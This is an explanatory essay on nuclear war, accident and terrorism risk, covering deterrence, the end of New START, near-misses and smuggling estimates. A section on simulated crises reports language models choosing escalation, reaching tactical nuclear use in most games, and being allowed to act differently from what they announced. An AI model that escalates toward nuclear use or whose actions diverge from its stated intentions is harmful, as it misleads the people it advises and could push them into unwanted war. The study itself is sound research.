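Kristensen and Korda explain that multiple-warhead missiles put leaders under pressure in a crisis to launch before they lose their weapons. Let *F* be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, *S* the loss if the enemy strikes first, and *p* the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Ignoring every other consideration, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *S*, so striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If both arsenals are secure, striking first barely reduces the loss. For example, if *F* is 95 million deaths and *S* is 100 million, a leader would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If a first strike could disarm the enemy and reduce *F* to 20 million, any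 probability above 20% would be enough. Each leader also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more suspicious. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The usual remedy is to put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find. Another is to keep land-based missiles ready to launch before enemy warheads arrive. According to Kristensen and Korda, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American.

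Missile defences can upset the balance even though they only shoot down incoming weapons. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike, so the rival sees it as part of a plan to attack. The superpowers recognised this in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting such defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

States keep building nuclear weapons because every improvement in an enemy's accuracy, sensors or defences makes them doubt that they could still retaliate after a first strike. In theory, a secure second strike should end the race, because more weapons add little once retaliation is certain.

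### China's build-up and the end of New START

China is the clearest current example. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, and SIPRI estimates that it had about 620 in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 600 that July, with more in production. China has built about 320 missile silos in its deserts since 2020, and the US Defense Department projects more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

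Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s Nuclear Buildup* that China has always sized its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main enemy. China had almost no weapons that could reach American territory, and its leaders feared that American precision weapons and missile defences could destroy or intercept those few. Many in Washington instead regard the current buildup as a rush for parity with the United States, or as preparation to coerce China's neighbours.

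If Zhang is right, a state can stop racing when it believes its deterrent is safe, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would not predict. Some of the evidence supports him. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China stores the vast majority of its warheads away from their missiles, and that it has put multiple warheads on fewer missiles than it could have. But SIPRI reports that China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. American planners cannot see Chinese intentions, and a force built to survive an attack looks much like one built to threaten. Kyle Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argues that the United States should respond by loading more warheads onto its missiles, but that would give China another reason to build.

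The United States and Russia have lost the last treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and required inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, without inspections. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American answer.

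Russia then announced that it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. That month, an American official said he knew of no agreement to stay within them, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The Trump administration holds that a treaty with only one rival no longer makes sense when there are several. China refuses to join talks until the two largest nuclear powers have made cuts.

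The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed nuclear arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists calculates in *The Aftermath* that the United States could go from 400 warheads on its land-based missiles to a maximum of 800, and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. It could also load up to 800 weapons on bombers, some within days. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 on submarines and hundreds on bombers. If both countries did everything possible, their deployed forces could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely. It is more concerned that planners without inspections or data will assume the worst, as they did during the missile gap.

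Diplomacy has not replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why has there been no nuclear war?

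The great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. There are three competing explanations for this, which lead to different predictions.

Deterrence theorists hold that leaders avoided war because they expected it to destroy their countries. If so, nuclear states should avoid large wars with rivals who can retaliate, and the danger of war should grow when arsenals become vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union did avoid such a war. Nuclear neighbours have fought, but only in limited conflicts, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999. In May 2025 Indian aircraft and missiles struck Pakistani bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. It is hard to think of a limited war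 that would refute the theory, since even in this case supporters can cite the restraint while critics cite the strikes on nuclear bases.

Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons largely to moral revulsion. A taboo should restrain states even when the enemy cannot retaliate in kind, so it fits the American decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet decision not to use them in Afghanistan, better than deterrence does. The taboo does not explain why the superpowers avoided a conventional war with each other. It may also be weaker than it seems. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may feel more bound by the taboo than the public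 does, but they are accountable to the public.

Mueller thinks nuclear weapons made little difference and that the major powers would have stayed at peace without them. In his view, the countries that had fought the Second World War already knew that another world war would be a very bad idea, and no one since then has had a sensible military reason to use a nuclear weapon. But the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second, and leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seem to have feared nuclear war in particular, not just another world war.

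We can't tell from history whether nuclear weapons kept the peace, because they were first used in the same month that the Second World War ended, which leaves no post-war period without them for comparison. The peace may also be partly luck. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the normal variation in war over the past two centuries.

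The danger of war between states depends on which explanation is right. If deterrence kept the peace, the danger is real and depends on technical details such as how many missiles would survive an attack. If the taboo kept the peace, a single use of the bomb could make others more likely. If Mueller is right, nuclear war was never very likely, and the only reason to rank it first is the number of people it would kill.

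### How racing adds to the danger

The American war plan of 1949 called for 133 bombs, while a war in the 1980s could have involved tens of thousands of weapons, many of them far more powerful. Extra weapons add danger in peacetime too. American aircraft have not stood on nuclear alert since the early 1990s, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that loading live bombs onto them would expose the bombs to accidents and terrorist attack.

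Nuclear races also draw in more states. Mueller attributes much of the spread to fear, with China arming against the United States and the Soviet Union, India against China, and Pakistan against India. Two nuclear states form one pair and nine form 36, although most of those pairs are not rivals. North Korea has probably assembled about 60 warheads, Britain has raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260, and France plans to enlarge its stockpile.

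Nuclear weapons have still spread much more slowly than people expected. Kennedy warned in 1960 that ten to twenty countries might have the bomb by 1964. Allison credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and decades of American diplomacy for the slow spread. Mueller thinks most governments concluded that the weapons were costly, dangerous and not very useful. He adds that efforts to stop the spread have killed more people than the spread itself. Well over 100,000 people died in the Iraq War, which the American government justified mainly by the need to keep such weapons from Saddam Hussein.

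The most serious effect may be on decision times. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner, so a president who receives a warning of attack already has only minutes to decide whether to believe it. According to the US Defense Department, China planned for decades to absorb an attack before replying, but is now building the means to launch on warning. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their command systems in the hope of deciding faster than the enemy. He fears that leaders under stress will trust a machine's confident output over their own judgement. Kristensen and Korda assume that, for now, AI mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not with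 decisions to launch.

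## How close have accidents and false alarms come to nuclear war?

As far as anyone knows, no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and no state has launched one because of a false alarm, but some incidents came close. An accidental explosion might have destroyed one city, while a mistaken launch could have started a general nuclear war. Unauthorised use could have led to either.

### Accidental detonation

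On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains how one of the bombs nearly went off, using records from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

1. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew were supposed to remove from the cockpit. This armed the bomb's generator.
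2. The bomb fell free, which pulled out a cable and turned on the power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. The signal got no further than the ready-safe switch, which the crew had left on "safe".

One bomb in the 1961 Goldsboro accident had several safety devices, but most responded to a fall from an aircraft, so they gave little protection in a crash that made the bomb fall. The other bomb's parachute did not open, and its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

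Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). In an internal film, Sandia engineers said the incident could be seen as the bomb working exactly as designed or as every switch but one operating. The second view is more worrying and hard to dismiss, because the engineers knew of more than 30 incidents in which a ready-safe switch had moved accidentally.

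The US Defense Department counts 32 serious accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, in a list reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). None caused even a partial nuclear explosion. But in eleven of the first twelve, the fissile material was not inside the bomb, so those accidents did not test the safety devices. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy weapons with the material sealed inside, so that bombers could be kept ready to attack at short notice. In 1958, less than three years before the Goldsboro crash, a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion with such a weapon "approaches zero".

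The official count is probably too low. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) notes that the department listed 17 accidents in 1968 and 27 in 1977. It also notes that the department's latest list omits four launch accidents at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968. Russia has published no comparable list.

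Two bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material over wide areas. They helped persuade the air force to stop keeping armed bombers in the air. A safety review then set a new limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of an accidental detonation for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more.

Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps* explains how designers tried to prevent accidental detonation. Each weapon has "weak links", parts that it needs in order to detonate and that fail early in a fire or crash. It also has "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a special signal that a short circuit in the weapon's power supply cannot produce. Designers package the two together so that both are exposed to the same heat or shock, and the weak link breaks before the strong link can give way. The newest weapons also use a conventional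 explosive that does not go off on impact or in a fire.

These improvements reached the stockpile slowly. In the mid-1970s Sandia engineers identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable, partly because no accidental detonation had occurred.

### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always detonate when leaders order its use and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because every extra lock is another part that can fail in war. In 1959 Thomas Power, the general in charge of American bombers, called for "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction.

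Coded locks on nuclear weapons became common only after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop a pilot from flying off with one. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. American commanders were less keen on locks for their own long-range forces. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977, which the air force denies. British missile submarines still have no coded locks, because an attack that destroyed London might also destroy the means of sending a code.

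A coup can leave it unclear whose order is valid. In April 1961 French generals seized power in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, while French scientists were preparing to test a nuclear device in the Algerian desert. Maurice Challe, one of the generals, reportedly asked the officer in charge to keep the device for the rebels instead of setting it off. The government ordered the test to go ahead, and the device exploded on 25 April as the coup was collapsing. Historians disagree about whether the coup hastened the test, and little evidence suggests the rebels seriously tried to take the device.

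Locks are less useful when senior officials are among the plotters. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, plotters cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, including those of the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. One of the plotters was the defence minister, who had a briefcase of his own.

### The submarine B-59

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He and Khrushchev did not want a war, but neither had full control over his forces.

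On 27 October American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the message apparently never reached the submarine. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature on board had passed 45°C, and the officers could not tell whether war had started.

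According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet veterans doubt that Savitsky gave the order. In Arkhipov's own account, the worst moment came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. The crew had orders not to use the torpedo without Moscow's permission, but they did not need a code to fire it.

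### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

| Date | What the system reported | Real cause | Who judged it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a training exercise on the live warning system | American duty officers and senior commanders | About 6 minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles flying towards the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov | About 5 minutes |
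| 25 January 1995 | A missile rising off Norway, possibly from an American submarine | A Norwegian research rocket | President Boris Yeltsin and his military chiefs | Less than 10 minutes |

During a false alarm in 1979, American fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers called off the alert after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles. In 1995, a Norwegian rocket launch set off an alarm in Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase, and the alarm ended when radar showed the rocket heading out to sea.

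Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, reported a missile warning as a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) credits his decision alone with averting a possible catastrophe. That is probably too strong, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors could still have waited for Soviet radar, which showed nothing. But US-Soviet relations were very bad, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders would have been ready to believe a report of an attack.

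How much officers should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a serious false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm means about a 0.1% chance that an attack is under way. If the chance during a crisis is one in a hundred, the same alarm means a chance of about 91%. A false alarm that officers can safely dismiss in peacetime could therefore start a war in a crisis like that of October 1962.

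### Are such failures inevitable?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear accidents and false alarms to compare two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. According to the first, training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make serious accidents extremely rare. According to the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. Sagan expected the record to support the first theory but found more evidence for the second.

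One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

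Sagan also argues that backup systems can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there to watch an American warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken cable. If its bombs had exploded, they could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders would have lost contact with both, as in a real attack.

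Defenders of the system reply that the safeguards worked every time. Other sensors contradicted the false alarms, officers checked them, and no president or general secretary came close to ordering an attack. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats each incident as a war that only luck prevented, but it does not show that the risk was small. Three safe outcomes are compatible with very different levels of risk. If each alarm like the three in the table had a 50% chance of ending in a launch, all three would still end safely one time in eight, and with a 1% chance they would nearly always end safely.

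Near misses are better evidence of how a disaster could happen than of how likely one is. They show that data meant for training can look like a real attack and that a crash can arm a bomb. The chance that the last working safeguard would have failed is much harder to measure. Nobody knows, for example, how likely Savitsky was to listen to Arkhipov.

### Is a false alarm an accident or a war?

A launch on a false alarm would be an accident that starts a war between states. The American military makes a similar distinction, calling a weapons accident a "Broken Arrow" if it creates no risk of nuclear war and a "Nucflash" if it might lead to war, as the Nuclear Museum's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) explains. The 1979 alarm is not on the Defense Department's list of 32 accidents because it involved no mishap to a weapon.

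Whether we classify deaths by cause or by effect can change whether state war or accident ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deliberate attack accounts for 60,000 expected deaths a year, war after a false alarm for 90,000, and accidental detonation for 1,000. If we classify by effect, war after a false alarm counts as state war, which then ranks higher, with 150,000 expected deaths to 1,000 for accident. If we classify by cause, it counts as accident, which then ranks higher, with 91,000 to 60,000 for state war.

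There are good reasons for both methods. A faulty sensor can start a war only if two states have missiles aimed at each other and each thinks an attack plausible, so rivalry is part of the cause. But better sensors or longer decision times could prevent an inadvertent war even if the rivalry continued, while doing little to prevent a deliberate one. Any estimate should therefore list inadvertent war separately. Otherwise, it can safely support the claim that war is a greater risk than accident only if "accident" means an accidental detonation.

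A Sandia study warned in 1959 that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". If the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, American leaders would have had to decide very quickly whether the Soviet Union was responsible.

### What would obedience change?

Obedient AI would not act without its controllers' approval, so it should reduce the equivalents of accidental detonation and unauthorised use. It would not prevent the equivalent of a launch on a false alarm, because the leader makes the mistake in that case.

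An obedient AI could still doubt a warning. No Soviet leader wanted to start a war over a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds, so an AI that did what its controllers intended might have told them that the evidence was weak, as Petrov did. It might also have been better at spotting the error. But it would not refuse an order from a leader who still believed the attack was real, and it would replace some of the people who might hesitate.

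Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the risk of false alarms. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers the added risk modest because computers already process most early-warning data. He is more cautious about systems that recommend a course of action to the president. Others at the roundtable for which he wrote worried about speed, and one pointed out that slow human channels can calm a crisis by giving governments time to talk.

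P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks the fear of machines launching missiles distracts from more likely dangers. His *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes three ways AI could lead people to start a war.

- **Arms racing.** China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads. Singer doubts that any leader would accept being that far behind in AI, because many believe that a small lead could be decisive and permanent.
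- **Miscalculation.** Governments can count a rival's missiles but cannot easily judge its AI. Faked images have already misled heads of state, and the first clash between two military AI systems will probably happen in a real conflict, where nobody can predict the result.
- **Machine speed.** Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons can get close to their targets before radar detects them. Singer estimates that they could cut a leader's time to respond from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten.

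All three could happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want. The argument about speed is the least new, because missiles from nearby submarines already leave very little time.

The Soviet Union had a semi-automated system, Perimetr, that could enable a retaliatory launch without further action by the leadership once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Long offers it as a counterexample to Singer, who argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to give up control and is too confident that leaders will never hand over the decision to launch. Soviet leaders did not trust their generals with that decision and had no clear line of succession. A ruler in the same position might trust an obedient AI more than a general.

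For now, the evidence favours Singer. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is prioritising other uses of AI, such as planning and intelligence analysis, over nuclear operations. Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it requires and software could still narrow the options a leader sees. He also wants the nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would make false alarms from any source less dangerous.

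### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the best-known experiment on AI and nuclear escalation. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a side generally gained territory by escalating further than its opponent.

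Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the new action but couldn't see that it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. The games became more dangerous when models faced a deadline. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a time limit. Singer's claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time is misleading, because the figure is a share of games, not decisions.

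All-out nuclear war occurred in three of the 21 games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Payne explains this but still counts both wars in GPT-5.2's totals, which is the classification problem again. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the rule could only make actions more extreme and that it did so 46 times. The two accidental wars also ended their games immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to say that it had made a mistake.

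The results are weak evidence of how often real crises would escalate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three. The rules also rewarded escalation, so a cautious player was likely to lose. Panda and Reddie (2026) add in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that such games provide evidence about language models, not human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down.

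More detailed scenarios have given less extreme results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of wars such as a conflict over Taiwan. The first nuclear strike usually came when a side was about to lose the conventional war, and the fighting often stayed limited.

No government is known to be planning to let a chatbot launch missiles, but Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. When Claude threatened an all-out nuclear attack in one war game, it cited its assigned role as the aggressor and a line in its briefing that the opportunity might not come again. An adviser that follows a leader's stated goal this closely could push a crisis towards a war the leader does not want.

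## Why has no terrorist group set off a nuclear weapon?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has obtained enough fissile material to build a nuclear weapon. At least two groups tried, and in the 2000s several prominent American officials and scientists expected one to succeed within a decade or so. Analysts still disagree about whether those forecasters overestimated the terrorists or governments secured the material in time.

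A bomb that detonates on command would work as well for a terrorist as for a president. The reason no terrorist group has set one off must therefore be that such bombs are hard to get, or that a group that had one would choose not to detonate it.

### The chain of obstacles

A terrorist group has to obtain a weapon or the fissile material for one, build a working device if it has only the material, move the device to a target and detonate it. It also has to keep the plot secret, possibly for years. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* distinguishes three ways of getting a weapon. A nuclear state could sell or give the group one, thieves could take a weapon or material from a badly guarded site, or the group could build its own device from material it had acquired illegally.

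Failure at any step ends the attempt, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a group has a 30% chance of getting the material, 40% of building a device, 50% of moving it undetected and 70% of detonating it, its overall chance of success is only about 4%, even though each step has at least a 30% chance.

In *The Atomic Terrorist*, Mueller (2008) divides the most likely plot into 20 steps. A group with an even chance of completing each step would succeed about once in a million attempts, or about once in 3.5 billion if the chance were one in three.

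Such figures depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides the plot. If it has four steps, each with an even chance of success, the plot has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding. If the analyst splits each step into five and still gives each one an even chance, the same plot has about a one in a million chance.

Multiplying average odds also assumes that a group that succeeds at one step is no more likely than any other to succeed at the next. But a rich, patient and skilled group would do better at every step. If one group in ten has a 90% chance at each step and the other nine have about 46%, the average chance at each step is still 50%, but a group picked at random gets through all 20 steps about once in 82 attempts. Nearly all of that risk comes from the capable tenth. A very low estimate therefore depends more on the belief that no highly capable group will try than on the number of obstacles.

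Allison (2009) raises other objections to Mueller's list in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*. A group would have to complete some of the steps before it tried to get material, so the probability of those steps would be 100% by the time an attempt began. It could skip others, such as sending a technical team to the target country in advance. Mueller also assumes that the material's owners would notice a theft, but in 18 documented cases of trafficking in weapons-usable material, nobody had reported the material missing.

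Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object to the whole method. Engineers use it for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly steady rates, whereas terrorists change their plans in response to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, so the overall benefit was close to zero. Downes and Hobbs also argue that the reasoning is circular. To estimate how likely a group is to try the black market, an analyst must already understand the group's whole strategy, which is what the analyst is using the model to find out.

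### What Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had about $1 billion and its own chemical weapons factory, and intelligence agencies were not watching it. Its members looked for uranium on a sheep station in Western Australia and for weapons and expertise in Russia. The cult never got fissile material and put its effort into chemical and biological weapons instead.

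Al-Qaeda's interest lasted longer. A former member told an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan for about $1.5 million in the early 1990s. The sellers may have been swindlers. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called getting weapons of mass destruction "a religious duty". He and his deputy later met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan to discuss nuclear weapons. The American-led invasion in late 2001 destroyed al-Qaeda's headquarters and training camps. Mueller considers the evidence of its nuclear intentions "ludicrous" at worst and "merely dubious" at best, but Allison points out that the 9/11 Commission took it seriously.

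The Islamic State, which held much of Iraq and Syria from 2014, left weaker evidence of seeking nuclear weapons. Belgian police found that members involved in attacks in 2015 had surveillance footage connected with a nuclear research centre. Nobody has shown that they planned to build a bomb.

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both failed at the first obstacle, so their attempts provide almost no evidence about the later ones. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies believed al-Qaeda could have made a crude device if it had obtained the material. Several retired American bomb designers have also thought a small group could do this. Mueller thinks it would be extraordinarily difficult. The designers know far more about the physics than he does, but after careers in weapons laboratories they may underestimate how hard the work would be for fugitives.

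### How much nuclear material has gone missing?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped official control. Member states reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency considers 359 of these, nearly 8%, likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine the intent in another 1,120, according to NEI Magazine. It considers the remaining 3,147 unconnected with trafficking or malicious use. Many of those involved careless disposal, such as a radioactive source in a load of scrap metal.

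Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and most of that material was unsuitable for a bomb. Trafficking cases between 1993 and 2019 included 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. Bunn and Roth (2017) count about 20 seizures of stolen weapons-usable material over 25 years. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material were of a few grams, but a small number were of kilograms, most recently in 1994.

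The typical smuggler appears to be an opportunist who wants money. In 2006 police in Georgia arrested a Russian, Oleg Khinsagov, with 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. He had offered it as a sample and said he could supply kilograms more.

Recent reports give little sign that smuggling is growing. The IAEA (2025) judged only three of the 147 incidents reported for 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. The number of reported incidents rose to 236 in 2025, according to Energy Jobline (2026). That does not necessarily mean more smuggling, because states report voluntarily and can report old incidents late.

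Seizures are a poor guide to how much material is missing, because they include only what police caught. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told the US Senate in 2008 that in nearly every case nobody had noticed the loss until the material turned up. The IAEA does not know how many sales succeed. A large hidden stock is possible, but in three decades no buyer has used stolen material in a bomb.

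### The forecasts and what became of them

In a 2004 book, Graham Allison wrote that terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years, unless governments did much more to stop them. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014. In the article *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) writes that he was happy to lose, and puts the chance of such an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. No such attack happened by then either.

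Allison defends the first forecast by comparing it to a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads. One toss that lands tails proves very little, and he thinks it would take a lifetime of such decades to prove him wrong. He is right that the record does not refute him, since at those odds two decades in a row would pass without an attack 24% of the time. But someone who in 2004 was evenly torn between Allison's figure and a 1% chance per decade should now be about 80% confident in the lower one.

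Bunn published a mathematical model in 2006 that gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years. It combined the chance that a group would try each route with the chance that it would succeed, which Bunn put at 30% and 20% for the black market. Downes and Hobbs point out that he had only two cases to draw on, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and that both had failed to get any material. Bunn acknowledged this limit. Two attempts would both fail 64% of the time if the true success rate were 20%, and 16% of the time even if it were 60%.

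In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, security experts' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years also averaged 29%. The question covered attacks by anyone, including states, though Allison presents the result as an estimate of nuclear terrorism. Most of the experts thought terrorists were more likely than states to carry out such an attack, but their average for terrorism alone would have been somewhat below 29%.

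The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, gave one of the highest estimates. He told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Chance of ten years without the event, if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear explosion anywhere | More than 50% in ten years | Less than 50% |
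| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone | 29% in ten years | 71% |
| Bunn, 2006 | Terrorist nuclear attack anywhere | 29% in ten years | 71% |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city | 20% a year | 11% |
| Mueller, 2008 | Success of a single attempt | Less than one in a million | Nearly 100%, unless attempts are very common |

Downes and Hobbs found that expert estimates of the probability of a terrorist nuclear attack ran from one in three billion (Mueller) to more than one in two (Allison), a difference of nine orders of magnitude. They treat both figures as yearly probabilities, which slightly exaggerates the gap. Allison's estimate covered ten years, which is about 7% a year, and Mueller's was for a single attempt. If one group made an attempt every year, the two estimates would still differ by more than eight orders of magnitude.

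Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning there is so little relevant data that any number is misleading. They compare it to the risk of an alien invasion. They think the models help analysts organise their thoughts and see where they disagree. Their argument is persuasive about the low estimates, since decades without an attack would be likely whether the yearly chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion. It is less persuasive about the highest estimates. At Garwin's 20% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion was only about 1%, so either he was wrong or the odds fell sharply after he spoke.

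### Was the task too hard, or did governments change the odds?

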